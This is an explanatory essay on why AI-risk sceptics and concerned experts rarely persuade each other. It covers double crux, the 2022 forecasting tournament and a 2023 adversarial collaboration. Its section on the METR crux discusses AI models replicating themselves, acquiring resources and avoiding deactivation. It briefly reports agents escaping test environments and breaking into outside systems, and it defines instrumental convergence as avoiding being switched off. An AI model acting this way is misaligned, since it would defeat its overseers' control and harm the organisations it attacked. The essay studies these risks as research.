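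If Ana feels no urge to correct her numbers, she probably has other reasons for wanting the company to wait, and the claim was only a strong consideration. Lewis predicted that people trained to find cruxes would break this rule more than a quarter of the time, and offered to bet on it. Dan replied that CFAR couldn't collect such data at the time, and that he wasn't sure he disagreed with the prediction.

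Lewis feared that looking for cruxes could also do harm. Two people who agree that their whole disagreement depends on one claim may be giving that claim too much weight. If they then settle it and converge, they may end up more confident and further from the truth. But one defender of double crux said he had often seen people begin with a single, rigid position and then describe a more complicated set of reasons once they started to double crux.

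CFAR's other replies mostly defended a looser idea. Dan said being a crux is a matter of degree, and having a one-syllable word for it makes it easier to ask whether the point under discussion would change anyone's mind. Another defender said people with twelve reasons for a belief can still look for the one that would shift their view most. Lewis replied that this was sensible advice but no longer double crux.

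Lewis preferred a method he had seen very good philosophers use. Each person offers the considerations that most affect their confidence. They rank these by how much discussing each one is likely to change someone's mind, start at the top, and move on when progress slows. Sabien estimated that this overlapped with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis estimated 25%. Tyre has since described a similar method that he sometimes uses. He writes down all the key considerations and works through them one at a time, with a firm facilitator to keep people from jumping between them, which they almost always try to do.

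Lewis seems to have the stronger argument about the strict definition, and CFAR partly conceded the point in practice. The instructor who accepted the 5% estimate said that CFAR had increasingly taught the "spirit of double crux", which includes looking for your own cruxes and making claims easier to test. Sabien argued that the strict version is still useful as a teaching device, because telling people to look for cruxes somehow makes them open-minded, while just telling them to be open-minded doesn't. The workshop comparison is the only direct evidence for that claim.

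### How much the testimonials count for

Sabien was distressed that critics ignored CFAR's experience. CFAR had taught double crux to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short courses at conferences. It had dropped other classes that didn't work and kept this one. He acknowledged that plenty of graduates had asked for help and still left confused, but he didn't think they were the majority.

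Lewis replied that he would expect similar testimonials if the technique did nothing. Some participants had paid thousands of dollars to attend, and they enjoyed the company and the instructors. The instructors had developed the technique, and CFAR depended on its reputation. He pointed out that alternative medicine can produce far more satisfied customers than CFAR with treatments that do no better than a placebo in proper trials. He thought this should worry CFAR's staff as much as outsiders, since the staff teach people about these biases.

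Sabien accepted that self-deception and social pressure were reasonable hypotheses, and named results that would change his mind. One was that at least half of the people who had reported valuable experiences in his presence later found that the benefit hadn't lasted. He also invited sceptics to double crux with him in public, and said nobody had accepted. Lewis declined because he thought one more convert, even himself, would add little to the hundreds CFAR already had.

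Lewis is right that we can't tell from the testimonials whether the technique works or people just enjoyed the session. They do show that many people find the method tolerable, which is useful when they might otherwise quarrel. A follow-up survey of the kind Sabien described would have taken little effort and been more informative than another public conversation.

### AI risk and the method's limited spread

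CFAR hoped that double crux would help people think about existential risk, but documented attempts to use it on AI risk are hard to find. The examples supporters offered in 2017 were about other topics. Sarah Constantin wrote up a conversation with Salvatier about whether the rationalist community, the circle around CFAR and LessWrong, was producing valuable intellectual work. Raymond Arnold and another LessWrong user discussed whether a Harry Potter novel about rationality belonged on the site's front page. Lewis admired how the participants argued but couldn't find a double crux in either case.

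In *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, Arnold asked why the technique had barely spread beyond people close to CFAR. At local meetups, people who wanted to practise often couldn't find anything to disagree about, because they already shared most of their beliefs or quickly realised that their opinions weren't very strong. When they did find a real disagreement, it was often about deep moral intuitions that no fact would settle. Online, people disagreed often but didn't trust each other enough to admit what would change their minds.

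Double crux is very hard to use against insularity because the people who trust each other enough to do it are often those who already agree. Tyre thought it was ideal for two people with similar goals who disagree about what to do, and Dan warned against applying it to disagreements in general. An AI sceptic and someone who expects a catastrophe may well have similar goals, but they usually lack mutual trust and shared assumptions.

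Arnold added that some disputes lead back to the question of how to judge evidence. He suggested this might be why the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early advocate of worrying about AI, had never resolved their long argument. One person who replied had twice tried to double crux a practical question and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although both participants were utilitarians. Others counted this as progress, since the two had at least found out what they disagreed about.

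Several of Arnold's readers asked for a full public example. Others explained that there were so few because people who change their minds in public give their critics something to use against them. The conversations are also hard for outsiders to follow, because each person is responding to the other's particular beliefs. One reader who had watched Constantin's conversation said the two could have changed each other's minds without discussing the points she cared about. Even a successful double crux between a sceptic and a concerned researcher might therefore do little for anyone else.

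Two people can also agree on a crux that neither knows enough to judge. A reader of Sabien's chapter had seen this happen, and compared it to two people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. The people the reader watched searched their own beliefs for a testable claim when they should have opened a textbook. Some questions about AI risk are like this, and for those, talking to an expert or reading for a few hours might improve accuracy more than double crux would.

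The technique has also proved difficult to teach. *Some thoughts on double crux* describes learning it at a CFAR workshop and finding it useful with partners who were also trying to follow it. But after a three-day event to teach CFAR's material to friends, the writer didn't think any of them had started using it. Sabien maintained that people need to learn double crux in person, with help, which limits how many AI sceptics it is likely to reach.

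People have not abandoned double crux. Enthusiasts announced meetups in 2022 and 2023 and a "Double Crux Bot" in January 2024, and an overview of training routes into AI safety linked to the handbook chapter in July 2026. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre partly agrees with people who tell him that the framework matters less than habits such as paraphrasing the other person and being open to changing your mind. He had earlier written that CFAR's class was most valuable for spreading the word "crux". Rosenberg and colleagues later used forecasts to measure how much each proposed crux would change people's views.

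## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It measured whether people changed their minds, which CFAR's workshop questionnaire did not, and it involved many more people. The 169 participants put probabilities on dozens of future events, argued about them online for months, and could win money for good arguments, but very few changed their probabilities much.

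### Who took part and how it worked

Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that people kept citing the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, although these were one person's figures. He and Tetlock wanted estimates from a large group.

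The organizers recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to take part. Three superforecasters also told him that they wouldn't enjoy the tournament because they thought the experts were simply wrong.

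The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with other experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

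Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and together wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an earlier proposal, had called for tournaments that would still hold people strictly accountable for short-term accuracy. The organisers could do this for questions that would resolve within a few years. They also gave cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Accuracy was harder to reward on questions about 2050 and 2100, because few people will work for a prize they might receive in 78 years, and nobody would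 be alive to receive one for correctly predicting extinction. For these questions, the organisers rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts.

### What the two groups predicted

The final medians for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
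| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

In the expert column, the first two rows show the AI experts' figures, and the last two show those of experts in all fields.

The experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, presumably because the historical record gives a reasonable base rate. They also largely agreed that advanced AI was coming. On a definition that listed many capabilities, the experts expected it by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed much more about its effects. The AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put this at 2 to 3%.

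The teams' written summaries explain some of the gap. Those who gave low estimates argued that it would be hard to kill almost everyone, including people on small islands and in remote forests, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt those people down. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and keep them away from critical infrastructure. Those who gave higher estimates replied that people would hand control to AI because doing so would be much more efficient, and that there might be only a few chances to get an AI's goals right.

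After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from 0.225% among those who answered the survey, and the AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Much of the increase may be due to a change in wording rather than greater worry about such AI. The earlier question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one just said "human extinction", and the two groups had already put extinction from any cause at 1% and 6%.

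Small changes in a survey can also greatly change people's estimates of such low probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public about the probability of extinction from AI, their median answer was 2%, between the medians of the two groups. When it asked again after showing them the known probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people chose the lowest probability on whatever list they saw. Experts and superforecasters may be harder to sway, but Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on them.

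The groups had similar priorities despite their different forecasts. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave the largest share to AI.

### How far they moved

In the first stage, the AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, these figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their estimate. Their final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

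Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". The fall is statistically significant on a standard test only if each person's forecast is independent of the others', which is doubtful after months of discussion. The experts might also have been reacting to news about AI safety. And 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so if the first and last medians cover different people, some of the change could reflect who left.

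Some conversations changed people's forecasts. Karger saw participants thank someone for pointing out a fact they had overlooked, then update their estimates. In other conversations, an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the two would repeat themselves.

The researchers could not tell whether the discussion made anyone more accurate, because too few people forecast the short-range questions both early and late to allow a comparison. Karger called this a flaw in the project.

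### Forecasts of other people's forecasts

The tournament rewarded forecasts about the distant future using a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability for an event, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closest predictions got the highest scores. The institute hoped the scores would be an early sign of whose long-range forecasts to trust, and there is some evidence that people who score well are also more accurate about the near future.

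Participants who scored high on predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of experts on this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. Superforecasters also scored better than experts overall.

People who worried less may have predicted others' forecasts better because their own opinions happened to be closer to the medians, not because they had better judgment. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 20%, Ben thinks it is 1%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. The actual medians are 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Ana misses them by 17 and almost 20 percentage points, and Ben by 2 and less than 1. Ben gets a much better score, although he has shown no special insight into other people or into AI.

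The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other's habits.

Reciprocal scoring is more useful for measuring how well people understand their opponents. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. This fits McCluskey's admission that he had mostly forgotten about the smart people who thought AI was hype. Someone who makes this mistake may prepare the wrong arguments, because they expect to argue over details with people who reject the whole idea.

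### Why so few people changed their minds

In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the participants hadn't engaged with the subject enough. Many had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and he doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

McCluskey's account supports this. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI would ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the person began to think the problem might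 be solvable. But McCluskey suspected this person had other objections that never came up.

He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. If the other teams also lacked this expertise, the superforecasters had less reason to defer to the experts on how AI would develop.

Activity also fell as the tournament went on, according to Damien Laird, another participant. A member of one team recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion at all. Some people gave answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050. One participant, commenting publicly on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they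 had forgotten the details. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls because they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds.

Others had a better experience, and one thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages. The institute also found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which low effort alone does not easily explain. McCluskey thought discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, so more time would probably not have helped much, though a narrower focus might have. Rosenberg and colleagues ran a 2023 study with fewer people and a single topic, and in their write-up they considered whether its results supported Alexander's explanation.

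The order of the stages may also have been a problem. Participants spent the second stage among people like themselves, which usually produces group polarization, and only then met the other side. One participant wondered whether this had encouraged stubborn loyalty to the team. The order evidently didn't drive the two groups further apart overall, since both medians for extinction from AI fell and the gap narrowed, but it might have made people less willing to listen.

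Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no one will be able to embarrass them by proving them wrong. In support, they point out that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

A more charitable reading is that someone who expects AI to improve exponentially can honestly predict modest changes at first and enormous ones later. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the beginning of an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line. The mistakes about other people's forecasts are better evidence of bias, but they concern the proponents of AI risk and don't explain why the superforecasters were so hard to persuade.

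### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

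Both groups underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. The experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results AI systems achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, while the superforecasters had given 7% to 20%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

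The biggest surprise was AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

The experts had thought the result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. By Bayes' rule, someone who had been equally inclined to trust either group about the speed of AI progress should now be about 79% inclined to trust the experts, which is a big change for one question. But the experts also did badly on it, with a Brier score of 0.84 to the superforecasters' 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

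This is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction by 2100. Both groups already expected advanced AI well before then, and disagreed mainly about what would follow. Faster progress might leave less time to make AI safe, so it should probably raise estimates of the risk somewhat. But Alexander doubted that people who put the risk at 0.4% were reasoning that way. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most had not changed their minds.

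The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of each risk by 2100. If short-range accuracy were a good guide to long-range judgment, the most accurate participants should have leaned towards one view of the risks. This doesn't show that worried and unworried people are equally likely to be right about 2100. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and Karger had found that the people most and least worried about AI made similar short-range forecasts, so we can't use the accuracy of those forecasts to tell which group is right about the rest of the century.

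Even survival until 2100 would provide very little evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who gives extinction from AI by then a 3% chance gives a 97% chance that it won't happen, while someone who gives it a 0.38% chance gives a 99.62% chance that it won't. If you trusted both equally today, reaching 2100 without extinction from AI would raise your trust in the second person only from 50% to 50.7%.

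Combining forecasts did clearly improve accuracy on the resolved questions. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who is more accurate than 84% of the others. Individual errors partly cancel out in the median, so this improvement doesn't require anyone to be persuaded.

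The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

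## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI risk sceptics and concerned experts

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study partly to test whether a more intensive discussion, limited to AI, would bring the two camps closer than the tournament had. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May searching together for cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute published the full results, and a peer-reviewed version followed in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

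### Who took part and what they did

All eleven sceptics came from the tournament, where their reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. To find the eleven concerned participants, the researchers first asked for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that funded the study. They then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

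The researchers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Sceptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. They also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent programme on sceptical arguments for the concerned group.

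Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about eleven of the best into precise questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four questions, some of which were reworked from the quick rounds. Nearly all the questions concerned events that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event, then made a conditional forecast, which was the chance that AI would cause an existential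 catastrophe by 2100 if that event occurred.

The collaboration defined existential catastrophe very strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
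| Sceptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants' mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried.

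The conversations probably explain little of the fall in the concerned participants' forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, one from 25% to 20% and one from 21% to 18%, a total of 38 percentage points. All eleven concerned forecasts together fell by about 51 points, so these three account for roughly three-quarters of the fall. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think an AI takeover more likely but an existential catastrophe less likely, and one gave no reason.

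The sceptics' results count against Scott Alexander's suggestion that people in the tournament hadn't engaged with the arguments enough. They typically spent 80 hours on a single topic, with experts to question, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. But the researchers had chosen people who stayed below 1% in the tournament and so had already resisted the arguments for months. Someone new to the subject might be easier to persuade. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against a lack of engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

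### Whether the two sides understood each other

To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues compared how each camp described its own best arguments in the final survey with how the other camp described them.

The lists matched well. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants attributed all three arguments to them. The sceptics knew that their opponents worried about rapid progress, careless companies and the difficulty of alignment. They also knew about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

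One of the sceptics' main arguments was that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. The concerned group's summary of the sceptics' views did not include this among its main points, although it turned out to be one of the largest differences between the two groups. The sceptics, for their part, were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that a good argument for worrying was the need to be careful about extremely dangerous possibilities even when they are unlikely.

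Letting each side grade the other's summaries would have been a stricter test. The researchers judged the match themselves and didn't directly ask participants whether they felt understood. When asked about the other group in general, seven sceptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. Some participants complained that their opponents still misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to achieve.

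### Value of information

In a double crux conversation, people decide for themselves whether a claim would change their minds. The 2023 study measured this using a question's value of information (VOI), which is how much a person's belief is expected to change when they learn the answer. A question has a high VOI if the answer would greatly change the person's forecast and the person isn't already sure of the answer.

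Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a particular breakthrough in AI safety by 2030. Her forecast will fall to 6.2% if the breakthrough happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal her present forecast (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). The researchers therefore only had to ask what people would think if an event happened, and could calculate what the same people should think if it didn't.

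To turn this into a score, the researchers used a logarithmic measure of uncertainty known as entropy. For a forecast *p*, it is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. VOI is a person's entropy now minus the average entropy they expect to have once they know the answer. With logarithms to base 10, Ana's entropy is 0.244 now. It would be 0.101 if the breakthrough happened and 0.264 if it didn't, for a weighted average of 0.232. The question would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty. A crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

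Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On a linear scale, the changes in the sceptics' forecasts would have looked unimportant.

Even so, people with very low forecasts can't expect to raise them much. Suppose Ben puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and let *q* be the chance that he will one day put it at 1% or more. His forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts he might hold later, or he would already have a reason to change it. That average is at least *q* × 1%, even if he drops to zero in every other case, so *q* can't be more than 10%. If he would otherwise drop only to 0.05%, the limit is about 5%. The chance that he will ever reach 20%, the concerned participants' final median, is at most 0.5%.

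Ana's estimate could change much more. At 25%, she could, without contradicting herself, expect a 75% chance of one day falling to 1%, provided that she would otherwise become almost certain of catastrophe. So a sceptic isn't necessarily being stubborn in saying that hardly any single discovery is likely to change their mind much. This follows from their confidence, although the confidence itself may be a mistake.

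The scores were low in both groups. Each person's most informative question would remove a median of 5.3% of their uncertainty among the concerned participants and 9.5% among the sceptics. Six questions would remove no uncertainty for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

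Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier study of AI forecasts to compare these scores with. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied the same measure to 75 questions they developed from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

### Waiting for one's own side

For each group, the question resolving by 2030 with the highest median value of information was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The median sceptic thought this 5% likely and would raise their own estimate of the risk to 1% if it happened. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant thought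 this 20% likely and would lower their own estimate to 6% if it happened.

Each side was less interested in the other's experts than in its own. It would make no difference to the median sceptic if the alignment researchers changed their minds. "They seem to think very differently to me", said one sceptic, under the alias Gus, who saw no reason to follow them if they later changed their minds. The concerned participants would learn something if the superforecasters became more worried, but much less than from the alignment researchers.

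Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than following their peers to fit in. That is a sensible way to use other people's judgment, but it could also delay a group's response to new evidence. If every superforecaster waits for the others to become worried, each may take the others' calm as evidence that nothing has changed.

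Apart from this interest in their peers, the two groups shared no top questions. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, whether major powers would go to war, and whether AI would develop dangerous abilities. The sceptics were more interested in new technologies that could kill everyone and in AI systems that actually seized power or swung an election. Research that settled one side's main uncertainties would therefore often do little to resolve the other's.

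### Value of discrimination and the best shared crux

A question can matter a great deal to two people without bringing their views closer. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the gap between their views is expected to narrow or widen when they learn the answer. A convergent crux narrows the gap on average, and a divergent crux widens it.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect convergent crux with one person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI made the economy grow explosively by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ only because the first thinks such growth is 1% likely and the second 44%, so they will agree almost completely by 2030, once they know whether it happened.

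None of the real questions came close to this. The best of them was about METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude, by 31 December 2030, that the most advanced models could do three things:

- devise effective strategies for "autonomous replication", which means copying themselves without human help
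- effectively acquire resources
- avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild"

The groups' median answers, from the version on which people spent an hour, were:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by the end of 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if it happens | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.10% | 22.78% |

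The finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%, partly because its members disagreed about what the finding would imply. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators could catch such abilities, or expected the news to lead to better policy.

The researchers calculated the expected gap for all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic, Blake, was at 0.2% and the concerned participant, Yael, was at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reported the three abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19. Blake thought the finding was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely,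 which the researchers combined into 22%.

On this basis, they expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48. The second figure is the original gap reduced by 5.35%, a percentage that comes from their logarithmic scale. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7. By either calculation, the best shared crux in the study would remove only about one point of disagreement.

Even that narrowing depends on whose probabilities you use. With Yael's own probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can expect new evidence to push their forecast in a particular direction without contradicting themselves. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does.

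The question would reduce disagreement much more for some pairs. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic who thought the finding 1% likely, and Riley, a concerned participant who thought it 55% likely. Counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best question was the best for only seven.

The most divergent crux was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. If they did, Riley's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 15%, and if they didn't, it would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the gap between Riley's and Claire's estimates would probably widen.

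These results fit poorly with the CFAR instructors' impression that one belief often accounts for most of a disagreement. But the study looked only at events that could happen by 2030, and two people might share a crux about events in 2060. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which could change their views much more than any single event.

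### Whether the METR question has been answered

The question still appears to be open. By October 2026, AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems, but no evaluator seems to have published a finding that the most advanced models have all three abilities in the wild. The question can't be answered "no" before the end of 2030.

It may also be hard to agree on the answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong argued that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the rest for models designed to run on specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. James, a sceptic, had the opposite worry, that the three abilities might be present in a form too weak to lead to disaster.

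The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published new forecasts from the same 22 people, so it is unclear whether recent events have changed their views as they predicted. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed other forecasters, reports that in May and June 2026 both experts and superforecasters thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. That question is much broader than one about existential catastrophe, so two groups can agree on it and still disagree greatly about extinction.

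An early positive answer to the METR question would probably not bring the two sides closer together. It would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Most of the convergence in the researchers' calculation comes from the possibility that there is no such finding by 2030 and the concerned participants become slightly less worried.

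### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These were extinction caused by AI or by people misusing it, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians were:

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
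|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned participants put it at 40%. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years. The sceptics may be even closer to the concerned group than the last row suggests, because their figures for the three periods add up to about 40%. This differs from the 30% implied by the last row because medians of separate answers don't have to total 100%.

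The two sides agree partly because the list of outcomes is long, so they can give similar totals while worrying about different things. The median concerned participant saw a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic saw a 0.02% chance. The sceptics were slightly more pessimistic about people misusing AI in ways that badly damaged human well-being, at 4% compared with 2%.

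The two groups also expected AI's influence to grow at very different speeds. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

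The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be very hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. Machines may take much longer to develop physical skills than intelligence, and an AI would need those skills to control resources. Companies might run out of useful training data, or decide that the most powerful systems cost too much to use. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

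### Different ideas of good evidence

Some disagreements had little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans would carry on safely beside something much more intelligent, given that the arrival of humans had driven so many large animals to extinction.

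Teshi, a concerned participant, described this as a difference in how the two sides set up the calculation. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and get a low chance of extinction. Concerned people instead multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a low chance of survival.

Both methods should give the same answer if people estimate each step correctly. But long lists make any outcome look unlikely if people leave out the other ways it could happen. For example, an AI might fail to carry out one plan that would kill everyone and succeed with another, and humanity might survive even though one of the supposed requirements for survival failed.

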